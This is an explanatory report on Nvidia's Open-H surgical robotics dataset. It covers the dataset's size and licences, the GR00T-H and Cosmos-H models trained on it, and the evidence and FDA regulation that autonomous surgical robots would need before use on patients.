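Nvidia calls the model a research simulator that nobody has validated for patient care, and warns that a realistic picture does not establish that the tissue behaves correctly. The model covers one operation and two instruments, a grasper on the left and an electric cutting hook on the right. These instruments are enough to free the gallbladder from the liver, but closing the duct normally takes a clip applier, so the model cannot simulate much of the most dangerous part of the operation.

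Nvidia's list of further work includes complete operations, checks of the tissue's mechanics, benchmarks developed with surgeons, and training robots to perform particular steps on their own. Checking the simulator will be much harder for this work than it was for stitching. Zbinden and colleagues could compare their simulator with 240 real attempts, many of them by half-trained policies that often failed, but running such policies on patients would be unethical. Developers can test on pig organs outside the body or replay the movements from recorded operations, though those recordings mostly show what happens when a surgeon does the right thing. A simulator would be most useful for predicting the effects of dangerous mistakes in a living patient, but those predictions are also the hardest to check.

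The IT company HCLTech has trained Nvidia's larger Cosmos 3 Super model on Open-H and released an early test version of the resulting simulator, *Cosmos-3-H-Surgical-Simulator-alpha*. The simulator also takes movements in groups of 12. HCLTech is asking for comments while training continues.

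## Whether Open-H is the largest such dataset and how open it is

Nelson and colleagues describe Open-H as the largest open dataset of medical robotic video with synchronised kinematics. The claim is true by a wide margin, but only with all of those qualifiers. There are larger collections of surgical video without kinematics and of robot recordings from outside medicine, and robot makers may hold larger archives of their own. The paper's one-line summary leaves out "open", and outsiders can't check that broader claim.

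### What Open-H is larger than

Nelson and colleagues compare Open-H with four earlier public collections that contain kinematics.

| Dataset | Hours | Episodes | Robot platforms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JIGSAWS | about 3 | 103 | 1 |
| SutureBot | about 6 | 1,890 | 1 |
| Expanded CRCD | about 7 | 80 | 1 |
| ImitateCholec | about 20 | about 18,000 | 1 |
| Open-H | 780 | 125,815 | 20 |

JIGSAWS, a set of exercises on a da Vinci surgical robot, was the field's main benchmark for more than a decade. The Expanded CRCD consists of mock gallbladder removals. None of the four datasets shows an operation on a patient.

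Open-H has 39 times as many hours as ImitateCholec but only seven times as many episodes, because ImitateCholec's episodes average about four seconds. Without CMR's contribution, Open-H would still have 279 hours, 14 times as many as ImitateCholec. Excluding the simulated recordings as well leaves about 195 hours, nearly ten times as many. The physical dVRK recordings alone, at about 95 hours, would exceed every other dataset in the table.

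Open-H also contains the SutureBot recordings and probably much of ImitateCholec, so the table partly compares Open-H with its own data. Subtracting all 26 hours of those two earlier datasets from Open-H would hardly change the result.

No larger collection with kinematics seems to have appeared since April. SutureBot2, a Johns Hopkins dataset of stitching in pork belly, contains 20 hours of data. *SurgTAP-3D* (November 2026) presents a dataset that tracks how instruments and tissue move in three dimensions in video of real operations. It still describes the shortage of large datasets with synchronised kinematics as a main obstacle to surgical automation.

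At least two collections of surgical video are larger than Open-H. LEMON was already longer, at 938 hours. In June, *SurgAtlas* (Bellos, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) presented 2,391 hours of open and keyhole surgery with descriptions in words, about three times the length of Open-H. A developer can use such video to train a model to recognize instruments or describe an operation, but it lacks the movement data that behavior cloning needs.

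Better software could make this difference less important. SurgVIL estimated instrument movements from public video and used them to train policies, with some success. If such estimates become accurate, thousands of hours of ordinary surgical video could be used to train robots. Open-H would then matter less for its size and more for its real kinematic data, which researchers could use to check the estimates.

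It's reasonable to suspect that Intuitive or CMR holds a larger private collection than Open-H, but neither company has published the size of its archive, so nobody outside can confirm this. Kim and colleagues noted that da Vinci systems often record both video and kinematics, and Intuitive counted more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. Keeping one hour from every thousandth procedure that year would yield about 3,100 hours, four times as much as Open-H. CMR may also hold far more data than it shared.

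Open-H is small compared with general robot datasets. In 2023, Open X-Embodiment had more than a million episodes (recorded robot movements), about eight times as many as Open-H. In November 2026, Nvidia released 100,000 hours of Human-1M, which is first-person video of people at work with tracked head and hand movements. According to O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, the full collection is a million hours, and Nvidia is keeping the other 900,000 private.

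Docca (2026) says in Nvidia's announcement, *Practice Makes Precise*, that the open 100,000 hours helped train GR00T 2, Nvidia's newest general robot model. According to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, the model's training data included about 403,000 hours of human video and 23,500 hours of teleoperated robot recordings. The teleoperated recordings are the closest equivalent to Open-H and total 30 times as many hours.

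These comparisons also depend on what "Open-H" refers to. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues describe it as 32 datasets from nine types of robot, with about 22 million frames. Those numbers match the mixture Nvidia used to train its video simulator. The full collection has 119 datasets and is much more varied.

### What the licenses allow

How open Open-H is depends on what "open" means. It does well on public downloads and commercial use, reasonably well on letting outsiders rebuild it, and less well on giving them a say in its future.

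Anyone can download the recordings without paying or signing an agreement, but their size is a practical obstacle. NVIDIA's dataset page, *PhysicalAI-Robotics-Open-H-Embodiment*, lists the size as 4.5 terabytes, which takes about four days to download at 100 megabits per second. A laboratory that needs only one robot or task can download just the relevant folders.

The data are under the Creative Commons license CC BY 4.0. Users may copy, change and sell the material, or train a commercial model on it, if they credit the source and indicate their changes. The licensor can't withdraw this permission from anyone who follows the terms. The license does not grant patent rights. It also does not waive the privacy rights of people in the recordings, so it doesn't settle the questions about patients' consent in Versius-500.

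Some of the university data is available under two licenses. Zhou and colleagues released SurgSync under CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use, and note that part of it is also in Open-H. The two licenses aren't necessarily a mistake, because a copyright holder can offer the same work on different terms. A company could use the Open-H copy commercially but not the rest of SurgSync, though a cautious one would ask Johns Hopkins to confirm that it meant to allow commercial use.

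The models have separate licenses.

| Item | License or stated terms | Commercial use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-H recordings | CC BY 4.0 | yes, with credit |
| GR00T-H (March 2026) | Nvidia OneWay Noncommercial License | no |
| GR00T-H-N1.7 (June 2026) | Nvidia Open Model License | yes |
| GR00T-H code | Apache 2.0 | yes |
| Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator | "commercially usable" | yes |
| Cosmos-H-Surgical | non-commercial | no |

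The OneWay license lets others use and modify the first GR00T-H for research or evaluation only. It is called "OneWay" because Nvidia and its affiliates may still make commercial use of the model and of what others build from it. Under the much more permissive Open Model License, a company may modify GR00T-H-N1.7, build it into a product and distribute its own version, as long as it passes on the license and a notice naming Nvidia. Apache 2.0, a common open-source license, lets anyone change and sell the code and grants patent rights from the contributors.

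All the published robot tests used the March model, which companies can't use commercially. They can build products on the June model, but Nvidia has published no test results for it. Permission to use a model commercially also doesn't cover using it on patients, and Nvidia states on its GR00T-H page that the model is not a medical device.

Models in the Cosmos-H family also have similar names but different terms of use. Nelson and colleagues call the simulator they trained on Open-H commercially usable, whereas Cosmos-H-Surgical is for non-commercial use. 许 reports that Nvidia gave developers both trained versions of Cosmos3-H-Dreams, the October simulator of gallbladder removal, along with the full training recipe. Developers can adapt that recipe to any other dataset that has synchronised video and movements. Whether they may sell the result depends on the license of the particular version.

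### Rebuilding the models

An outside group has most of what it needs to repeat the surgical post-training of GR00T-H. The recordings, the training code, the settings for each robot and each dataset's share of the mixture are public. According to Nvidia's model card, the team trained on 98% of the selected recordings and kept 2% for validation. Nvidia keeps the code for the March and June models on separate branches, so a group can still use the version tested in the paper.

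The surgical training runs are short enough for a well-equipped laboratory to repeat. Training GR00T-H took a day and a half, and training the simulator probably took about a week on 64 chips.

Outsiders still have to start from Nvidia's general model, because few could afford to repeat its training. They would also lack much of the data for GR00T 2, since the open part of Human-1M is only about a quarter as long as the human video used to train the model. These limits matter little for measuring what Open-H adds, because the models being compared can start from the same public weights. They are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what the general model learned, or to build a surgical model without relying on Nvidia.

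The choice of settings is also difficult to reproduce, because Nelson and colleagues' published recipe describes only the version they chose. Another group following it exactly would still not know how many alternatives failed, or whether the settings would suit a robot other than the dVRK.

### Who decides what happens to the collection

Laboratories can contribute recordings by following the public guidelines, but it is less clear how the steering group chooses its members or settles disagreements. Nvidia hosts the files under its own account, which gives it practical control over the official version.

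If Nvidia stopped maintaining Open-H, or the steering group rejected useful data, the license would let another organization copy the collection and continue it elsewhere. At least one other account has uploaded a copy, which Claru's *introvoyz041 physicalai robotics open h embodiment* lists under CC BY 4.0. A copy would preserve the existing recordings, but its maintainer would have to persuade CMR and the universities to contribute future ones.

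### Who has used Open-H since its release

Nvidia and its collaborators have been the most active users of Open-H, producing GR00T-H-N1.7, the Cosmos-H models and SurgVIL. Models from other companies include HCLTech's early simulator. There are few published uses compared with downloads, but papers take time to write and publish.

*Surgical Kinematics from Monocular Video with Learned Articulated Motion Constraints* (September 2026) makes the most substantial use of the recordings themselves. The paper is about recovering an instrument's movements from a single camera, which needs recordings in which the true movements are known. The team used 2,802 Open-H episodes, with 746,001 frames, from Johns Hopkins and the Hamlyn Centre in London. It split most of the episodes into three groups and tested on each group after training on the other two. It kept each episode's frames, for both arms, in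 the same group so the software couldn't score well by memorizing neighboring frames.

The team also tested depth estimates on simulated scenes from the Sano Centre, for which a simulator can supply exact depths. GR00T-H's developers had left these recordings out of its training mixture, so the study is good evidence that parts of Open-H can be useful even when they don't fit into a policy's training. However, the team kept only stretches of the main Johns Hopkins endoscopic video in which the instruments were visible and moving and the tracking agreed with the robot's records.

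*Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) used Open-H as a reference for human behavior. It describes a surgeon's console built from ordinary robot arms. A veterinarian practiced on it in simulation for 18 minutes, then used it for part of a gallbladder removal on a living pig. The robotic part took 32.5 minutes, including a 3.7-minute software failure.

The team compared the veterinarian's movements with 120 Versius recordings from human operations, using five measures of how operators managed their workspace and handled the controls. The recordings contain the positions of both hand controllers, how far the surgeon squeezed them, when the surgeon clutched, and how the robot scaled the movements. The team did not count them as 120 separate cases, because some came from the same procedure. It also treated the comparison as descriptive only, which is sensible given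 one pig, one operator and a different console.

Huang and colleagues, whose company recorded liposuction on pig tissue, compare their data with Open-H. They point out that Open-H has too few force readings and no cosmetic surgery. Both criticisms are fair, although the company has its own data to promote.

### The case for a shared pool

These studies support the most practical argument for Open-H, that it gives researchers recordings they could not make themselves. A small group building a new console cannot record surgeons operating on patients with a Versius. A group without a surgical robot can test software on dVRK recordings, and a group with a dVRK can try the same software on other robots.

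The common format also makes comparisons fairer. If two teams each test a tracking method on their own private recordings, a difference in their scores may only reflect cleaner video in one laboratory. With a shared collection, both can use the same episodes, but they still have to agree on which ones to hold back for testing, because public data can easily end up in a model's training data.

Openness has already helped people check claims about GR00T-H. Nelson and colleagues published the training mixture, which shows that the model had trained on SutureBot before the test that was meant to show how few SutureBot recordings it needed. If the model were closed, outsiders would have only the success rates. Because the weights are public, other laboratories with a suitable robot can also run their own tests.

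A newer objection is that general models may soon make a pooled surgical dataset unnecessary. 易 reports that GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time without demonstrations on 50 tasks the robot had not done before. Docca reports a success rate of 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. If surgery were similar, a laboratory could record a few stitches instead of collecting hundreds of hours of data.

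But the published examples include assembling toys and placing filter paper in a funnel, and success on household and factory tasks has poorly predicted success in surgery before. The comparison between GR00T-H and its base model also suggests that surgical data still helped a general model in 2026. It is unclear whether it would help GR00T 2 as much. Nvidia planned to release the model's weights and code in December 2026, so other groups should be able to compare versions trained with and without Open-H.

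### Dependence on CMR and Nvidia

Without CMR, Open-H would have only about 10 hours of operations on patients. If the company lost interest, the collection could stop gaining recordings of this kind, which universities are least able to supply. CMR can't revoke the license for data it has already shared, so the risk concerns future data. More recordings from CMR's robot would also do little to reduce the collection's dependence on one company.

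Nvidia designed GR00T-H for its own processors, and the model card lists only Nvidia hardware, in five families. A hospital or robot maker that builds on the model may therefore find it expensive to switch suppliers later. The recordings are ordinary video files and tables that work on any computer, so developers can train ACT or a competing company's model on them. They may also adapt GR00T-H's code to other chips, but most small laboratories will probably use the setup that already works.

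### Why market leaders may not share

Intuitive has not contributed to Open-H and doesn't seem to have stated a public position on it. The da Vinci recordings come mainly from universities that use the dVRK. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026) explains that the dVRK combines retired first-generation da Vinci hardware with new electronics and open-source software. More than 40 institutions have this equipment and can access every level of the robot's controls.

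As a result, Open-H contains many hours of data from da Vinci hardware but almost none from surgeons using it on patients. Policies trained on the dVRK may not work on Intuitive's current robots, which have different mechanics and software. Only Intuitive and the hospitals that use its robots could supply the missing data on a large scale, and hospitals may need both the company's cooperation and their patients' permission.

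Intuitive would lose part of its lead in experience by sharing its recordings. CC BY 4.0 gives it even less reason to contribute, because any company can train on CMR's recordings without sharing any of its own. A share-alike license wouldn't solve this, because it would require users to share adaptations of the Open-H material but not their separate recordings.

The project could instead restrict access to companies that contribute. That would give large companies a reason to join, but it would make the pool less useful to the small laboratories and independent testers who benefit most from it now. It might also fail to attract the market leader, which already has the most data and would gain the least from an exchange.

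CMR's example shows that a company can still decide that sharing is worthwhile, and other companies with small market shares could decide the same. Intuitive would probably do so only if Open-H led to tools that Intuitive could not build from its own larger archive, and the published results are still far from showing that.

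## What would have to be shown before use on patients

Researchers rank surgical robots from 0 to 5 by how much they decide on their own, much as engineers rank self-driving cars. The names of the levels vary slightly between papers, but the order is the same.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no autonomy | The robot copies the surgeon's hand movements and adds nothing | A basic teleoperated arm |
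| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon steers throughout, and the robot steadies, scales or limits the movements | Da Vinci, Versius |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a defined task and the robot carries it out | Maestro, when it moves its camera to follow an instrument |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot carries out a longer plan after the surgeon approves it | TSolution One, which cuts bone for joint replacements |
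| 4, high autonomy | The robot decides what to do during the operation while a surgeon supervises | None in hospitals; SRT-H comes closest in the laboratory |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation without a surgeon | None |

Nelson and colleagues place today's surgical robots at Level 1, which is true of most of them. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots are at Level 1, 6% are at Level 3, and none are at Level 4 or 5. Level 3 is easier to reach in bone surgery because a surgeon can clamp a bone in place and it keeps the shape it had in the scan, whereas a gallbladder changes shape as soon as an instrument touches it.

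The first steps beyond Level 1 in soft-tissue surgery are small. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, FDA official Heather Agler (2026) compares two cleared products that recognize instruments in the camera picture. Medtronic's Touch Surgery Aide only alerts the surgeon when an instrument leaves the view, while Moon Surgical's Maestro moves the camera to follow the instrument. If Maestro follows the wrong one, the surgeon briefly gets a bad view and can take over.

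GR00T-H worked at Level 2 in its tests, choosing its own movements when given an instruction such as "pick up the needle". The level describes only who makes the decisions, so a policy that dropped the needle half the time would still be at Level 2. If a program chose each instruction instead of a person, the combined system would move up the scale even if it were no better at stitching.

Whatever a robot can do in a laboratory, regulators must also authorize it for particular operations before a company may sell it for them. In July 2026, for instance, the FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's Ottava robot for general surgery, including gastric sleeves and appendectomies (BNN Bloomberg, *Johnson & Johnson's robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization*, 2026). GR00T-H has no such authorization, and NVIDIA excludes clinical deployment, patient care and medical decision-making from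 the model's intended uses.

### The argument for autonomy

Nelson and colleagues argue for autonomous surgery on the grounds that there will be too few surgeons, that patients' outcomes depend too much on who operates and where, and that machines could reduce both problems.

They support the first premise with a projection that the US will be short of 13,000 to 86,000 surgeons by 2036. This is almost certainly a mistake. The figure comes from a 2024 report for the Association of American Medical Colleges, which gives roughly that range for all physicians and about 10,000 to 20,000 for surgical specialties. That is still a serious shortage, but its upper end is less than a quarter of 86,000.

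A more basic objection is that a robot that needs a surgeon's constant attention saves the surgeon no time. Suppose a robot does the last 20 minutes of stitching in a two-hour operation. The hospital gains those 20 minutes only if the surgeon can safely leave or can watch several robots at once. Agler gives a similar reason for automating ventilators, which could let staff look after more patients in a pandemic. But staff usually have time to respond to a ventilator alarm, while a surgical robot can cut a duct in a second.

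Some of the shortage also comes from where surgeons live. Remote surgery could help with that without any autonomy, since a surgeon in a city could operate on a patient in a small town. But it would spread the same number of surgeon-hours over more places without adding any. Only a robot that works with little supervision would add many hours, and nobody is close to showing that such a robot is safe.

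The second premise, about uneven outcomes, has better support. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) had surgeons rate videos of 20 colleagues performing weight-loss surgery. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter had complications 14.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. Much of the difference between good and bad hospitals may come from work away from the operating table, such as choosing the right patients and noticing an infection early, which a robot that stitches perfectly would not improve. But the gap in this study is large enough that making technical skill more even could help patients substantially, even if skill explains only part of it.

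The third premise is the most doubtful. Agler lists greater consistency, fewer errors from fatigue and better access to care as potential benefits of autonomous devices, but also lists risks that could cancel them. A machine may make a mistake before anyone can stop it, or fail to adapt to unusual anatomy. People who supervise machines tend to lose track of what is happening and often defer to the machine even when it is wrong.

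Nelson and colleagues hope that autonomy will help places without specialists, but a robot that sometimes fails needs a surgeon nearby who can rescue the patient. The hospitals that most need the robot, those without such a surgeon, therefore can't use it safely. Developers can reasonably answer that they would start with short tasks that are easy to interrupt and extend them as evidence accumulates. This is a good argument for research and supervised automation, but the benefits would at first go mostly to hospitals that already have good surgeons.

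The three premises support autonomy to different degrees. To reduce differences in skill, a robot has to perform a step better than a mediocre surgeon, but a surgeon can still watch it. To relieve a shortage of surgeons, it has to work without a surgeon watching, which is much harder to achieve.

### How far other robots have gone

The most advanced result on gallbladders comes from SRT-H, which Axel Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins published in 2025 as a successor to the Surgical Robot Transformer. A high-level model takes in the images and outputs an instruction in words, such as the next step or a correction ("move the left arm to the right"). A low-level policy turns the instruction into movements. This gives the robot a way to recover from a missed grasp, because the high-level model can output a correction before going on to the next step.

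The team tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The robot had to find the duct and artery, place clips on them and cut between the clips, a sequence of 17 steps. It completed all eight without human help, though more slowly than a surgeon would. The team also varied the robot's starting position and changed the tissue's appearance with dyes that resemble blood.

This is a far better result than GR00T-H's 64% per step on pork belly, although the tasks differ and SRT-H specialized in this one. Eight out of eight is still a small sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 100%. Even the low end would be impressive. To complete 17 steps 63% of the time, a robot needs to succeed at each one about 97% of the time, if the steps are independent:

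$$0.97^{17} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.975^{17} \approx 0.65$$

However, the test began after the hard work of exposing the duct and artery, and an organ on a bench doesn't bleed. A surgeon who completed only 63% of these sequences safely would not be allowed to operate on patients, so eight successes are far from enough evidence for clinical use.

In *Surgical embodied intelligence for generalized task autonomy in laparoscopic robot-assisted surgery*, Long and colleagues (2025) automated simpler tasks but went further, testing some in a live animal. They trained policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Separate software estimated depth and outlined objects in the real camera images, so the policies could work on a real robot without further training. The team automated seven training exercises on a dVRK, five assistive tasks on animal tissue outside the body, and three tasks in a live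 animal, including pulling tissue aside and handling gauze.

These are useful jobs for an assistant, and a surgeon can correct most mistakes in them, but they require far less judgment than deciding which tube to cut. The trial shows that a learned policy can cope with some movement and bleeding, but not how often it would fail over hundreds of animals.

By late 2026, researchers had combined the two lines of work. At a conference in November, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig, according to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026). This resolves one doubt about SRT-H, whether such a robot could work at all in a body that breathes and bleeds, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot would work reliably.

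In August 2026, the US health research agency ARPA-H also announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including robots that treat strokes from inside the arteries (summarized in Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, 2026). The argument that robots could make up for a shortage of specialists is stronger for strokes than for gallbladder surgery. Brain tissue dies within minutes to hours, and a patient far from a specialist may die or be left disabled before reaching one, so even an imperfect robot might be better than waiting.

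### What GR00T-H lacks

Nelson and colleagues tested GR00T-H only on artificial materials and dead tissue in controlled laboratories. They write that nobody knows how it would perform on living tissue, which varies in stiffness, bleeds and moves. The policy also can't detect or respond to torn tissue, a failed instrument or a patient who moves. The team regards animal trials with regulatory oversight as necessary before anyone considers using any part of the system on people.

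Predicting a tear probably requires force readings, which GR00T-H doesn't receive and Open-H almost entirely lacks. Commercial hardware may make these readings easier to collect. Intuitive said in September 2026 that its da Vinci 5 had received European clearance for force feedback (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). Developers would still need many recordings in which someone pulled too hard.

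Instrument failures are difficult for GR00T-H partly because it doesn't use the robot's position measurements, so it can't compare where an arm should be with where it is. If a cable slips and the jaws don't close, the only sign is in the camera image, and the policy has no output for reporting a fault, so it will produce another 50 movements. A separate program could monitor the robot's sensors and stop the robot, and any product would probably need one.

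With regular new images, GR00T-H might follow slow patient movements such as breathing, but a cough is much faster. In the half-second that a supervising surgeon might need to react, an instrument moving at 5 centimetres a second travels 2.5 centimetres, far enough to reach the wrong vessel.

Stopping isn't always safe either. A robot that freezes with a needle halfway through a bowel wall leaves the surgeon to finish the step. The surgeon has to work out where the needle is, what the robot was doing and what has gone wrong, possibly after watching it work correctly for an hour. Tests of an autonomous robot should include handovers to surgeons at bad moments and measure what happens to the tissue.

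### What the FDA asks of surgical robots

In September 2026, the FDA published a 50-page draft on what companies should submit before selling a surgical robot. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, lists its main subjects:

- how stable the system is and how long it takes to respond;
- how accurately it controls the position and movement of instruments;
- the surgeon's view, software, wireless links and cybersecurity;
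- sterilization, clinical data, labeling and training.

The FDA's draft guidance applies to teleoperated robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner, according to Medmarc, an insurer of medical device companies. It excludes autonomous robots and robots whose console is outside the operating room, though the FDA notes that some of the advice may be relevant to them.

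Much of the draft would clearly apply to a learned policy, which needs an accurate robot with a short delay at least as much as a surgeon does, since a surgeon who feels the robot lagging can slow down. But a company could meet every requirement with a robot whose policy cuts the wrong duct, because the requirements are written for a robot whose movements are chosen by a competent person, and they test whether the robot carries those movements out.

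The FDA has started to consider how to evaluate medical robots with autonomous capabilities. Its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announced a public workshop for 2 and 3 December on the benefits and risks of autonomous and remotely operated robots. Medmarc lists terminology among the topics, so the agency was still discussing what to call these machines. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on surgical robots is also among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

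Outside groups have asked for changes to the September draft, including looser cybersecurity requirements, and for answers to questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Simulation matters for learned policies because developers would like to replace some physical tests with generated video, but surgical world models have not yet been accurate enough to justify much of that.

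### How a regulator would treat a learned policy

The FDA puts medical devices in three classes by risk. For a moderate-risk (Class II) device, a company can usually show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no such device exists, the company can apply through the De Novo route, as Johnson & Johnson did with Ottava. A high-risk (Class III) device needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires the company to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

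All surgical robots on the US market are in Class II, according to MedDeviceGuide. Agler warns that adding autonomy to a Class II device may make premarket approval (PMA) necessary. This makes sense for a robot that stitches on its own. The maker of a new teleoperated robot can show that a surgeon can do the same things with it as with da Vinci. A robot running GR00T-H has no obvious equivalent, since the company wants it to replace the surgeon's judgment.

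Agler lists several kinds of test that can reduce the risks, including bench tests, animal studies, clinical studies, validation of the algorithm and trials of how people use the device. In the talk that Health Data Management covered, Unberath argued that a robot carrying out a fixed plan is safe largely if it is accurate and repeatable, but that one using a learned policy to choose its next move also needs testing across the range of anatomy, situations and operating rooms it will encounter.

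The numbers add up quickly. Suppose surgeons cause a certain serious injury in 3 of every 1,000 operations, and a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its robot does no worse. If no injury occurs, it needs $n$ operations such that

$$(1 - 0.003)^n \leq 0.05$$

which gives about 1,000. A single injury would raise the number to nearly 1,600. And if all the operations were on patients with ordinary anatomy, they would show little about the unusual cases in which a policy is most likely to fail.

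In the first trials on patients, a surgeon would watch the robot and intervene when necessary, which protects the patients but makes the results harder to interpret. If the surgeon stopped the robot in 40 operations and no one was injured, some of those operations might have gone well without the intervention. Developers would have to count each intervention as a possible failure and report what the robot was about to do.

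This is a reason to start with tasks where mistakes are easy to see and undo, such as holding tissue or moving a camera. A company could collect thousands of examples at little risk to patients, but those examples would be only limited evidence about cutting.

### When the model changes

A surgical robot's maker can normally describe exactly what it wants to sell, but a model may change after the regulator has reviewed it. The surgeons' society SAGES (2025) points out that current device classes were designed for products with fixed functions. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, including how to test them before use and monitor them afterwards. It has not settled on rules, and it is unclear whether it would count a model that generates robot movements as generative AI, though testing and monitoring such a model would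 raise much the same problems either way.

A device maker may not control the underlying model. For example, a company halfway through animal trials with the first GR00T-H could not assume that its results applied to GR00T-H-N1.7. It could keep using the old version, because it can download and store the weights. This is an advantage of open models over those available only through the developer's servers, which the developer may update without the company's consent.

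The FDA is considering several ways to handle changes, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). A manufacturer might only have to document some changes in its own quality system, while others would need authorization first. It could also agree with the FDA in advance, through a predetermined change control plan, on which changes it may make and how it will test them.

Such a plan could matter a lot for surgical policies. Because cable wear differs between robots, a manufacturer might want to fine-tune the policy for every robot, and again after replacing instruments. Each hospital would soon have a slightly different model. A plan might allow this if every new version passed a fixed set of bench tests, and require a new application for larger changes, such as adding a new operation. It would be difficult to choose bench tests that reveal dangerous changes.

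The discussion paper also raises the possibility of a confidential file in which the developer of a general model describes it to the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers could refer to the file in their applications, but would still have to prove that their own products are safe and effective. Nvidia could therefore use such a file to reduce the paperwork for every robot company, but not to get GR00T-H approved for all of them at once.

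### Who is responsible for an error

With a teleoperated robot, responsibility is relatively clear. The surgeon is responsible for the movements they choose, and the manufacturer is responsible if the robot doesn't carry them out properly. SAGES warns that autonomous systems could make life-threatening errors without human oversight, but requiring a surgeon to watch doesn't by itself determine who is to blame for an error.

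If a robot cut the main bile duct while a surgeon was supervising, the manufacturer could argue that the surgeon should have pressed the stop button. The surgeon could answer that the instrument moved too quickly, and that it had made the same cut correctly in 200 earlier operations. The hospital that bought the robot, the team that fine-tuned the policy, and Nvidia would also have played a part, though Nvidia's terms make users responsible for complying with the law.

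It would be unfair to hold the surgeon responsible for an error that no attentive person could have stopped. If a manufacturer's safety case depends on the surgeon's supervision, the manufacturer should have to show that surgeons can notice the robot's errors and intervene in time. Where they can't, the manufacturer is mainly responsible, because it chose to let the robot act and is best placed to test it.

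Good records would make disputes easier to resolve. A robot could store the video, the instruction, the model version, the planned movements and when the surgeon took over. Investigators could then see whether the surgeon had two seconds to react or a tenth of a second. Surgeons may be reluctant to accept this because the records would also show their own mistakes.
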